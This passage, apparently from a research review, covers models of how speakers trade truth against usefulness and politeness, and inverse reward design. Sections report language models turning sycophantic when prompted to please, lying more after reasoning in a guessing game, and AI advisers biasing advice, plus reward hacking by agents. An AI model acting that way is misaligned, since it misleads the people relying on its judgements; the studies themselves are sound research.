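| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

At H = 1, the guide should name the spotted red mushroom. At H = 2 and H = 3, the guide should warn against blue, which keeps the forager off the worst mushroom here and is often useful elsewhere. From H = 4, the guide should talk about green. This doesn't help in this patch, where the forager will pick at random and lose a third of a point on average, but it is the most valuable thing to know everywhere else. The simulation by Sumers and colleagues follows the same sequence, from spotted red to blue to green.

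The full set of descriptions also includes false ones. At H = 2, the exaggeration "Spotted is worth +2" would score 0.81, higher than anything in the table. However, the people who later played the guide almost always told the truth.

The speaker follows the exponential choice rule, exp(β · U), with β = 10 in these simulations, so it doesn't always choose the best utterance. At H = 4, the utility of mentioning green is only 0.03 higher than that of mentioning blue, so the guide is just 1.4 times as likely to mention green. The workshop version of the model, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, adds up the rewards without dividing by H. This keeps the utterances in the same order but makes the guide favor the best one more strongly at long horizons. In the same example, the guide is 3.4 times as likely to mention green as blue. Which version is right depends on whether people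 choose their words more carefully when more is at stake, which the simulations can't show.

### When instructions stop paying

At H = 1, instructions earn the listener the theoretical maximum of 1.75, averaged over all 84 patches, because the guide can always name the best mushroom in view. Descriptions come close, earning 1.67 in the 2021 simulation, because a patch has only three mushrooms and there is often a feature that singles out the best one.

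Instructions do worse than descriptions as soon as the forager has a second patch to visit. Any given mushroom appears in only a third of patches, and in the rest the forager picks at random. Even the best instruction for unknown patches, "Take the spotted green mushroom", therefore has a future utility of 0.75. At H = 2, a guide who can only give instructions cannot average more than (1.75 + 0.75)/2 = 1.25. A guide who ignored the current patch and told every forager that green is worth +2 would average 1.28. When both kinds of utterance are available, the simulated speaker in the workshop paper uses only descriptions once H exceeds 2.

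The size of the patch matters too. If all nine mushrooms are on view, the speaker can still earn 3 by telling the listener to take the spotted green one. Saying "Green is worth +2" earns about 2, because the listener chooses among three green mushrooms at random. Sumers and colleagues repeated their simulations with different numbers of mushrooms per patch and found that larger patches favour instructions at short horizons. This limits the result, because a household robot usually has far more than three options, and a statement about one feature will seldom isolate the action its owner has in mind.

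### How people advised tourists

To see whether people talk like this, Sumers and colleagues asked participants on Prolific to play a guide who advises tourists. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the feature values. Each then saw 28 tourists, one at a time, with a picture of the patch the tourist was about to visit and an itinerary listing zero, one or three further patches (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). For each tourist, they picked "the most helpful utterance" from drop-down menus. They never found out which mushrooms the tourists took, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

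The menus offered all nine instructions but only 16 of the 30 descriptions. Choosing among 30 takes more effort than choosing among nine, so Sumers and colleagues removed descriptions that used the neutral features, red and solid, or the value 0. They also shuffled which features had which values between participants, in case people find colours more noticeable than patterns.

Of 119 people recruited, 99 passed the comprehension and attention checks. They produced 2,772 utterances: 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions otherwise. Individuals varied widely in how often they gave instructions, but nearly all shifted towards descriptions as the itinerary grew.

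What people said changed a lot between horizons 1 and 2 (χ² = 336.1, p < 0.001) and much less between horizons 2 and 4 (χ² = 40.3, p = 0.04). This roughly fits the model, in which instructions lose most of their advantage as soon as there is a second patch. But the second result is shaky because the test treats every utterance as independent, although each person supplied 28 of them. With a p-value of 0.04, accounting for that dependence could make the result non-significant. Both tests also compare all the kinds of utterance, so they would detect a change from one description to another as well as a change from instructing to describing.

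The paper's main text reports that 96 of 99 people used both kinds of utterance, but its appendix lists 93, along with three who only instructed and three who only described. The appendix figures add up to 99, so 93 is probably correct, and the 96 seems to come from subtracting only one of the groups of three.

People's instructions also show why a listener shouldn't follow them for long. In 57% of their instructions, people named a mushroom other than the spotted green one, the best of the nine. That is sensible in a patch without a spotted green mushroom, but a tourist who follows the same instruction in later patches will sometimes pass over a better one. The figure would have been 67% if people had given instructions equally often in every patch and always named the best mushroom there. They may have been more likely to instruct when the spotted green mushroom was in view, which would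 make sense because that instruction is also the most useful later.

The experiment made it fairly easy for people to behave like the model. The instructions explained how tourists would interpret each kind of utterance, including that a tourist would pick at random if the named mushroom was missing. The screen also labelled descriptions as "Teaching" and said that they give "general information". Someone who reads this and then sees a tourist with four patches to visit can choose "Teach" without much reasoning. The data therefore show that people can adapt to the horizon when the options and their effects are clear, but not how reliably they do so in ordinary speech.

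In ordinary speech, people also don't choose what to say from a fixed menu. Sumers and colleagues allow one utterance per tourist, with no follow-up or reply, and assume that both sides already know what every word refers to. Their model also leaves out planning, which a household robot needs. The robot's owner might also want to tell it something that is neither an instruction nor a value, such as that the kitchen door sticks.

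The model helps explain why teachers in the object-collecting game so rarely used imperatives. They wrote after a level had ended, when an instruction about the situation they had just watched would have been of no use. But they often gave praise or criticism, which the mushroom guide cannot do because the guide speaks before the forager acts.

### Telling compared with showing

A guide could also say nothing and pick some mushrooms while the tourist watches. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching in words with teaching by demonstration. Pairs of people played ten levels of a game like the object-collecting one, except that each object was worth +1 or −1 and the learner had 30 seconds to study a level before moving. After each level, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Afterwards, the learner had to give the value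 of each of the eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled in.

The first experiment varied the difficulty of the rule that determined the values. An easy rule depends on one feature, such as blue objects being good. A harder one combines features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest involves all three. Of 227 pairs, 208 finished. Learners did better overall with language than with demonstration, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the rule. The published regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer with language were about 1.2 times those with demonstration for the easiest rules, 2.3 times for the middle ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045).

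The second experiment, which 284 pairs finished, tested why language helps. Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from half the teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were and so had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did much worse. Even with the easiest rules, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations, although the teachers wrote more text than those who could see the features. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. Most teachers who demonstrated just played as well as they could, and 75% of their demonstrations reached the highest possible score, which requires knowing where the good objects are but not what they look like.

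In terms of the mushroom model, the teachers who couldn't see the features couldn't give descriptions. They could still refer to particular objects, as an instruction does, but those references were useless on the next level. The assumption that speaker and listener share a vocabulary of features is therefore more important than it looks. If a robot's features don't match the ones its owner talks about, describing may lose much of its advantage over instructing, and showing the robot what to do could work better.

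With the harder rules, though, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy while their learners found it difficult, because the learners had to work out the rule. Teachers and learners who used language largely agreed on how hard it was. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), found that language can be incomplete too. Many teachers wrote about the most valuable objects immediately ("pink circles") but mentioned less important facts ("triangles are worthless") only later or never. A reward-maximizing speaker with one message to send would also describe the most valuable feature, but a learner who hears nothing else still has to guess about the rest.

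Task difficulty had a similar effect on artificial agents that developed their own ways of communicating in a bandit task. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), demonstration worked better when the task was easy, but as the task became harder, language improved and demonstration got worse. The amount of teaching also matters. Moskvichev and colleagues studied people teaching visual categories, in work the Santa Fe Institute summarizes in *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023). Words and examples worked equally well when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, but words were more reliable when they could produce only a little. Teachers who could use both got the best results.

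## Truthful, exaggerated and polite feedback

The mushroom model wrongly predicts that guides will exaggerate. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should often say that spotted is worth +2 when it is worth +1. Participants in Sumers and colleagues' experiment could choose either statement, yet they kept to the truth.

### Why exaggeration should pay

Exaggeration helps because the model's listener follows the exponential choice rule and so sometimes picks a mushroom that looks worse. In the earlier patch of one spotted red, one solid red and one solid blue mushroom, a tourist who hears "Spotted is worth +1" gives the spotted mushroom a score of exp(3), or about 20, and each of the others a score of 1. The tourist then takes the spotted one 91% of the time and earns 0.82 on average. "Spotted is worth +2" raises its score to exp(6), or about 403, so the tourist takes it 99.5%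 of the time and earns 0.99 on average. A tourist who always took the mushroom that looked best would earn 1 after either statement.

Some false statements would help even that tourist. Suppose the patch has a solid red mushroom worth 0, a spotted blue one worth −1 and a striped red one worth −1. No true description singles out the solid red mushroom. The best true description, "Blue is worth −2", leaves the tourist to choose between the two red ones, for an average of −0.5. The false statement "Solid is worth +2" leads the tourist to the best mushroom.

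In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues counted how often a reward-maximizing speaker tells the truth. A speaker who had 30 possible descriptions and considered only the three objects in view was truthful 36% of the time. Random choice would be truthful 20% of the time, since six of the 30 descriptions are true. When the speaker planned for all nine objects, truthfulness rose to 53%, and a speaker who also chose the best message every time was always truthful. But that speaker always said "Green is worth +2", the highest value available. If "Green is worth +3" had been an option, it would have earned a noisy listener slightly more reward, and the speaker would have exaggerated.

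The human result is less decisive than it looks. Sumers and colleagues assumed a noisy listener, but the instructions told participants only that tourists would choose or avoid mushrooms "accordingly", so a participant who imagined a reliable tourist had little reason to exaggerate. Participants could also open a window showing every feature's true value, and copying that value is easier than working out a better one. People who gave the wrong value on more than one of eight check questions were excluded, but those questions offered only −1 and +1, so this wouldn't have removed people who exaggerate.

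Still, the model was wrong about what people say, and a listener that relies on it does worse as a result. Given "Spotted is worth +1", this pragmatic listener treats +2 as quite plausible, because it assumes a speaker who doesn't care which value is true. On the experiment's 1,569 descriptions, the pragmatic listener earned 0.07 less per choice than a literal listener that took them as true.

### A speaker who values truth and usefulness

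Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, proposed a speaker who cares about both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the combined utility as

U(u) = λ · U_useful(u) + (1 − λ) · U_true(u)

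Here U_useful is the mushroom model's present utility, and U_true is +1 if u is true and −1 if false. The weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about usefulness. The speaker chooses utterances with the same exponential rule as before.

A falsehood always lowers the speaker's utility by 2(1 − λ), so the speaker prefers it only when λ times the gain in reward exceeds that amount. The table applies this to the two patches above. Its last row uses the first patch again, but assumes that the guide's only true option doesn't help there.

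| True statement and its reward | False statement and its reward | Speaker prefers the false one if |
|---|---|---|
| "Spotted is worth +1": 0.82 | "Spotted is worth +2": 0.99 | λ > 0.92 |
| "Blue is worth −2": −0.50 | "Solid is worth +2": 0.00 | λ > 0.80 |
| "Green is worth +2": −0.33 | "Spotted is worth +2": 0.99 | λ > 0.60 |

So a speaker can give usefulness a lot of weight and still never exaggerate in the first case, because exaggerating gains so little. The same trade-off explains why standards of truthfulness vary with the situation. In Liu and colleagues' example, people round the time to the nearest five minutes when a stranger asks, but give the exact time to somebody setting a watch.

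Sumers and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In the first, participants' choices reflected both truth and usefulness, and neither alone explained them. The second set the two against each other, and participants made a graded trade-off instead of always putting one first. The documentation for a code library that re-implements the model, Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, lists the fitted values of λ for participants whom the experimenters steered towards truth, towards relevance or in neither direction:

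| Task | Steered towards truth | Not steered | Steered towards relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose freely among 30 descriptions | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Endorse a particular description or not | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

At λ = 0.55, a speaker prefers the true statement in all three earlier examples. At 0.75, the speaker prefers to exaggerate when the only true statement available is useless. λ depends on the units of reward, so these values don't mean that people care 55% or 75% about usefulness. If every mushroom were worth ten times as many points and λ stayed the same, usefulness would count for ten times as much relative to the fixed penalty for lying.

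Linglib also includes an optional penalty for negative statements, because participants in the first experiment preferred to say what was good and the main model left this unexplained. Nobody's feelings were at stake, so politeness is probably not the only reason that teachers in the object-collecting game so rarely described features as bad.

The truth term greatly affects what a listener can infer. Suppose the listener knows everything about the first patch except whether spotted is worth +1 or +2, considers both equally likely, and knows that the guide will state one of those values. If the guide cares only about reward, with a reliability β of 3, hearing "Spotted is worth +2" raises the listener's probability of +2 only from 50% to 52%, because the guide would probably have said it in either case. If the guide has the same β but also weighs truth, with λ = 0.55, the probability rises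 to 92%.

### Sparing feelings and seeming kind

Teachers more often say "good job" than state what a feature is worth. Such judgements raise another problem, because a person who judges somebody's work may not want to hurt them. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models this with a speaker, Ann, whose friend Bob has asked what she thought of his poem. The poem deserves between zero and three hearts. Ann can call it "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", or put "not" before any of these words.

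Ann's utility for an utterance u when the poem deserves s hearts is

U(u) = ω_inf · ln P(s | u) + ω_soc · E[V(s) | u] + ω_pres · ln P(φ | u) − C(u)

The first term rewards her for leading Bob to the right number of hearts. The second rewards her for making him think the poem is good, whatever its true quality. V(s) is how much Bob values a poem of quality s, which Yoon and colleagues set equal to its rating, and E is the average over what Bob believes after hearing her. The third term concerns how Ann appears to Bob. He tries to work out how she balances informing him against being kind, and she may want him to reach a particular conclusion. This balance is written φ, which is 1 for pure information and 0 for pure kindness. The weights ω are how much she cares about each goal, and C(u) is higher for longer utterances.

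This makes Bob a pragmatic listener who has to infer two things at once:

P(s, φ | u) ∝ P(u | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

To keep the reasoning from going on forever, Bob imagines a simpler Ann who balances information and kindness without worrying about how she appears. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly sure that the poem is bad and that she isn't trying to be kind. If she says "amazing", the poem may be excellent or she may just be being nice. Yoon and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. It is harder than the one in the object-collecting game because the praise may have nothing to do with the work.

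The appearance term explains phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". A speaker who only wanted to inform would call a bad poem "bad", which is shorter and more precise, while one who only wanted to please would call it "amazing". In the model, only a speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind prefers the longer, vaguer phrase, because it suggests that she cares about both goals even though she can't achieve both when the poem is bad.

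Yoon and colleagues settled on the three goals after several preliminary experiments and then ran a preregistered test, publishing their predictions and analysis plan in advance. Participants took the speaker's role in stories about poems, cakes and presentations, and chose among the eight phrases while trying to be informative, kind or both. The full model predicted their choices better than versions with only some of the goals. As Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, people who tried to be both informative and kind described bad work with more indirect, negated phrases, such as "not amazing" for a cake that deserved the lowest rating.

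Surprisingly, the fitted weight on appearance was highest, at 0.62, among people who were trying only to be informative. It was 0.54 for those with both goals and 0.44 for those trying to be kind. The informative group tried to project a balance of 0.49, about halfway between information and kindness, so even people instructed to be informative seem to have wanted to look kind as well.

### What "it was okay" says about quality

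"Okay" is not among the eight phrases, but it shows how politeness changes an inference. Suppose work is poor (0 points), middling (1) or good (2), each equally likely, and a reviewer can call it "bad", "okay" or "great". The literal listener's beliefs after each word, made up for this example, are:

| Word | Poor | Middling | Good | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
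| "Okay" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "Great" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

The reviewer chooses a word with probability proportional to exp(ln P(s | u) + k · average quality). The first term represents the wish to inform, and the second represents the wish to please, weighted by k. This simplified model leaves out the reviewer's concern for how they appear to others.

With k = 0, the reviewer calls middling work "okay" 67% of the time, and poor or good work "okay" 19% of the time each. A pragmatic listener who hears "okay" concludes that the work is middling with probability 0.64 and poor or good with probability 0.18 each, so the expected quality is exactly 1.

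With k = 1, the reviewer says "okay" of poor work more often, at 29%, because it sounds nicer than "bad". The reviewer says it of good work less often, at 10%, because "great" is both more accurate and more pleasant. On hearing "okay", the listener now gives poor work a probability of 0.29 and good work only 0.10. The expected quality falls to 0.81. The listener's expected quality for each word at three strengths of kindness is:

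| Word | No wish to please (k = 0) | Moderate (k = 1) | Strong (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| "Okay" | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| "Great" | 1.73 | 1.54 | 1.15 |

Any word implies lower quality when it comes from a kind reviewer than from a blunt one. "Okay" from a blunt reviewer is almost as good a sign as "great" from a very kind one.

If the listener doesn't know whether the reviewer is kind, the word is evidence about that too. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Hearing "great" raises the probability that the reviewer is kind from 50% to 70%, and the expected quality is 1.32. Hearing "bad" lowers the probability of a kind reviewer to 11%, so the listener can take the criticism almost at face value.

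### Language models as the ones giving feedback

Language models often judge people's work and other models' output, so the goals their choice of words implies matter to anyone learning from their comments. Murthy and colleagues gave language models the stories from the politeness study, with the eight phrases as multiple-choice options in random order and a scale of one to five stars in place of hearts. To get the literal meanings, they asked separately whether each phrase was true of each rating. They then used Bayesian inference to find the weights ω and the projected balance φ that best explained each model's choices.

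Murthy and colleagues tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. They compared versions that answer immediately with versions that reason first, at low or medium effort. Without any instruction about goals, reasoning raised φ by 0.23 at low effort and 0.21 at medium effort, so the answers projected more concern for information and less for kindness. The difference between the two effort levels was not significant. For Google and OpenAI, though, the version without reasoning was a different model (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), so something other than reasoning may have caused part of the change.

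Instructions changed the models' feedback more than they changed people's. When the models were prompted to make someone feel good, φ and the weight on information fell sharply, the weight on appearance rose, and the weight on actually making the listener feel good was low. Murthy and colleagues interpret this combination as sycophancy, in which a speaker puts more effort into seeming kind than into being kind or useful. They did not test this interpretation on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

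To see how training affects the balance, they further trained two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on preferences between pairs of answers. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and two training algorithms, DPO and PPO, for a total of eight combinations. UltraFeedback consists of synthetic ratings that emphasize following instructions, truthfulness and honesty, while HH-RLHF contains human judgements that emphasize helpfulness and harmlessness.

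The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But the starting model mattered more than the dataset or the algorithm, and Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout. With PPO, φ ended near 0.7 for every combination, while with DPO, Qwen's φ came close to 1. φ for humans ranged from 0.36 to 0.49. All the models had already gone through instruction training, so the experiment shows how further training adjusts the balance but not how the balance first arose.

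It is unclear how well the politeness model describes language models. Its mean squared error on held-out responses was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. The improvement is real, but random parameters are a weak baseline. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that goals other than information, kindness and appearance may better explain what language models write.

Liu and colleagues had earlier fitted the truth-and-usefulness model to seven language models playing the mushroom guide. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth. Letting models reason before answering shifted λ towards usefulness, with very strong evidence in four of the seven. Most models then told more falsehoods, and a larger share of those were helpful. This is compatible with the later result that reasoning favours information, because the two studies measure different trade-offs. Exaggeration can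 help the listener decide in the earlier study and spare the listener's feelings in the later one. More reasoning about what the listener will do could produce both results.

### The same words, different rewards

A learner that assigns each phrase a fixed score, as the sentiment tool in the object-collecting game does, cannot account for any of this, because it gives "great" the same value from a blunt teacher as from one who says it about everything. A learner that tracks who is speaking can estimate each teacher's kindness from many remarks, but it needs to see how that teacher reacts to work it knows is bad. Yoon and colleagues' model concerns people's feelings about their own creations. Teachers may well be less polite to a robot, and a learner that assumes too much kindness would discount honest praise.

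Speakers may also want to persuade. In an experiment called the Stick Contest, Hawkins and co-authors (2021) studied the "weak evidence effect", in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe the claim less. A pragmatic listener has good reason to react this way if the speaker is trying to persuade, since a persuader with stronger evidence would have used it. The same evidence from a neutral speaker should not have this effect. A pragmatic listener model explained people's judgements better than the alternatives did.

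*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) tested language models as advisers whose payoffs differed from those of the people they advised. Game theory predicts that such advisers will give only broad ranges, but the models revealed nearly everything they knew and added a constant upward bias, which was larger when the conflict of interest was greater. Asking them to be honest instead of maximizing their payoff made almost no difference. A learner that hears only one such adviser can ignore the constant because it doesn't change which action is best. Politeness is harder to correct for because no single adjustment works for every word. In the "okay" example, strong kindness lowers the quality implied by "great" by 0.58 and that implied by "bad" by only 0.19.

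## Inferring the reward from the speaker's choice of words

If a guide chooses words as the mushroom model predicts, a listener who knows the model can infer the guide's preferences from those words. Roboticists first developed this kind of inference for a more formal message, the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot.

### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain inverse reward design with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that produces this behaviour on her training ground, which has only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that simply maximizes that function drives into it.

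What Alice wrote is a proxy for what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour in the training environment that her true reward would score highly:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w is the list she has in mind, and M is the training environment. The robot takes route ξ in M when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) counts the features along that route, and E averages over the routes it might take. The parameter β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w from w̃.

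Suppose the training ground has two equally long routes, one across three squares of grass and one along a dirt path. Alice can write a proxy that penalizes grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one that rewards grass, which sends it across the grass. Before reading the proxy, the robot assigns equal probability to a square of grass being worth −1 or +1 to her. If it is worth −1, penalizing grass earns her 0 and rewarding it earns −3, so with β = 1 she penalizes it 95% of the time. If it is worth +1, she penalizes it only 5% of the time. So if the robot reads a proxy that penalizes grass, it can be 95% sure that she dislikes grass.

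Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice. The training ground has no lava, so its value affects neither route, and she would have written the same proxy in all three cases. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, even though the proxy, taken literally, puts its value at 0.

The calculation is harder than this example suggests, because the robot has to divide each score by the total score of all the proxies Alice could have written to get a probability. There may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to plan a route to score each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, one of which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the route β times and then applying inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations.

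Knowing that the value of lava is uncertain helps only if the robot plans cautiously. In the example, lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights from its beliefs and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If the sample includes a weight of −10 for lava, the robot goes around it. They acknowledge that the robot would also go around a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention.

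They tested the method on simulated maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that treated the proxy as evidence entered lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw readings per square. All the methods did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes took lava for the target.

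The method also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. In one test, two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training, but later one misidentified lava as the target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice would have wanted it to use, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified correctly. No human designer took part in any of these tests, and in some the researchers picked the proxies at random. The results therefore don't show that people choose reward functions as the formula assumes.

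Later methods need more input from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have her choose between suggested reward functions, and they select the comparisons that will reveal most about what she wants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), she writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot treats each one as an observation of the same underlying reward. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a single proxy reward function, collects people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, and corrects the proxy only where it had rewarded something too highly.

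### An utterance as a proxy reward

Ordinary requests have the same gap between what people say and what they want. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt to an AI agent as a proxy for the user's intent. The prompt omits unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user silently rejected.

Sumers and colleagues had already applied this idea to the mushroom guide. Their pragmatic listener infers the weights w from an utterance u, the patch in view s and the horizon H:

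L₁(w | u, s, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

In the speaker model, S₁, the guide tends to choose the utterance that will earn the forager the most over H mushrooms. The utterance corresponds to Alice's proxy, and the patch to her training ground. When the listener knows H, Sumers and colleagues call inferring the reward this way equivalent to inverse reward design. The calculation is easier here because the guide has only a few possible utterances, and the listener can score them all.

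Few people can write a reward function, but almost anyone can tell a robot what they like, even while it is working. A speaker can also mention things that are not present. The robot could not learn about lava from Alice's training ground, but she could have told it "Stay off lava" without having any nearby. A mushroom guide can warn a forager about a poisonous kind the forager has never seen.

Alice's robot knows which environment she designed her reward function for. The listener, however, can see the present situation but doesn't know how many later ones the speaker was thinking about, and so has to infer this horizon too.

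### What the rejected mushroom reveals

Suppose a patch holds only two mushrooms, a spotted green one and a spotted red one. The listener knows that either being spotted or being green is worth +1, considers the two possibilities equally likely, and knows that every other feature is worth 0. The guide, who could only recommend one mushroom or the other, says "Take the spotted green one." Let H = 1 and β = 3.

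| | If spotted is worth +1 | If green is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the spotted green mushroom | 1 | 1 |
| Reward of the spotted red mushroom | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that the guide recommends the green one | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Listener's belief after hearing it | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Both mushrooms have spots, so a guide who cared only about spots would name the green one half the time, while a guide who cared about green would almost always name it. The instruction raises the probability that green is the valuable feature from 0.5 to about 0.66. If the guide could also have said "Spotted is worth +1" or "Green is worth +1", the probability would be almost the same, at 0.65. Even with a perfectly reliable guide, it would rise only to 0.67, because a guide who cared only about spots could still have named the green mushroom by chance.

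The inference depends on what else was in the patch. If the second mushroom had been solid red, both kinds of guide would have recommended the spotted green one equally often, and the listener would have learned nothing about which feature mattered. If it had been solid green, the same words would have been evidence that spots mattered.

A literal listener learns nothing it can use in a patch without a spotted green mushroom. If it has to choose between a solid green mushroom and a spotted red one, it picks at random. The pragmatic listener, using the same exponential choice rule as before, picks the solid green mushroom 72% of the time.

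### Reading too much into an instruction

The pragmatic listener can make mistakes if it assumes the wrong horizon. Suppose there are four kinds of mushroom (spotted or solid, green or red) and each patch holds two of them. The listener knows that green is worth +1 and that red and solid are worth 0, but thinks spotted is equally likely to be worth 0 or +1. The patch in view has a solid green and a solid red mushroom. The guide, who can recommend any of the four kinds, says "Take the solid green one."

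If H = 1, the listener learns nothing about spots from this. Neither mushroom has any, so the guide would recommend the solid green one equally often whatever spots are worth. But if the listener assumes H = 4, they expect a guide who values spots to often say "Take the spotted green one", which doesn't help in this patch but is better advice for later ones. The guide didn't say this, so the listener raises the probability that spots are worthless from 0.5 to 0.60. If the guide was in fact thinking only about this patch, the listener should not have changed that probability.

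In simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that this mistake can make a pragmatic listener do worse than one that takes the words literally. This happened when the speaker was thinking only about the patch in view but the listener assumed a longer horizon.

### The case against assuming a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) had already raised a similar problem for robots that learn by watching people. In their example, a robot watches a person take a route that could cross either grass or pavement. The robot knows that pavement is always fine but not whether grass is. If grass is fine too, someone just going somewhere crosses it half the time, while someone teaching the robot always crosses it, to show that this is allowed.

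Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is off limits, and the person stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes the person was just walking, the probability that grass is off limits rises to two thirds. If it assumes the person was teaching, the probability rises to one. Assuming teaching lets the robot learn faster from a real teacher, but it also makes the robot draw too strong a conclusion from anyone who just happened to choose the pavement.

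In Milli and Dragan's terms, a "literal" person simply acts and a "pedagogic" person teaches, and a robot gets the same label as the kind of person it assumes. Their literal robot doesn't assume that the person was trying to inform it, but it still infers preferences from behaviour, so it is not a literal listener in the sense of the Rational Speech Acts model.

They prove a general result for any task in which human and robot share the same payoff U. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic human (here H means a person, not a horizon), and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that assume them. Then

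U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three steps. R₁ is by definition the best response to the teacher, H₁, so it does at least as well with H₁ as R₀ does. H₁ adapts to R₀, so H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, who isn't teaching, so R₁ can't do better with H₀. It follows that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher.

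This result is less useful than it looks for somebody building a robot, because it compares mistakes about two different people, and a builder can choose only the robot. The pedagogic robot is at least as good for a person who teaches, and the literal robot is at least as good for one who doesn't. Which to build depends on how many users teach and how bad each mistake is, and neither can be determined from the inequalities. They do show that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's.

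The experimental evidence raises more doubts about the pedagogic approach. Milli and Dragan reused data from an experiment by Ho and co-authors (2016), in which 60 people moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group was more likely than the first to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

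The robots then had to infer which of the eight reward functions each demonstrator had. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which goes against the first inequality, though the difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot's lack of advantage is still surprising, because its model of teachers used settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations.

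One possible reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the first group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

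In another model, each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. When everyone mixed them equally, which fitted the group best, the pedagogic robot still reached 97% accuracy. When each person had the mixture that fitted them individually, its accuracy fell to 90% again. It remained more accurate than the literal robot in these simulations, so variation between teachers explains only part of the result. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

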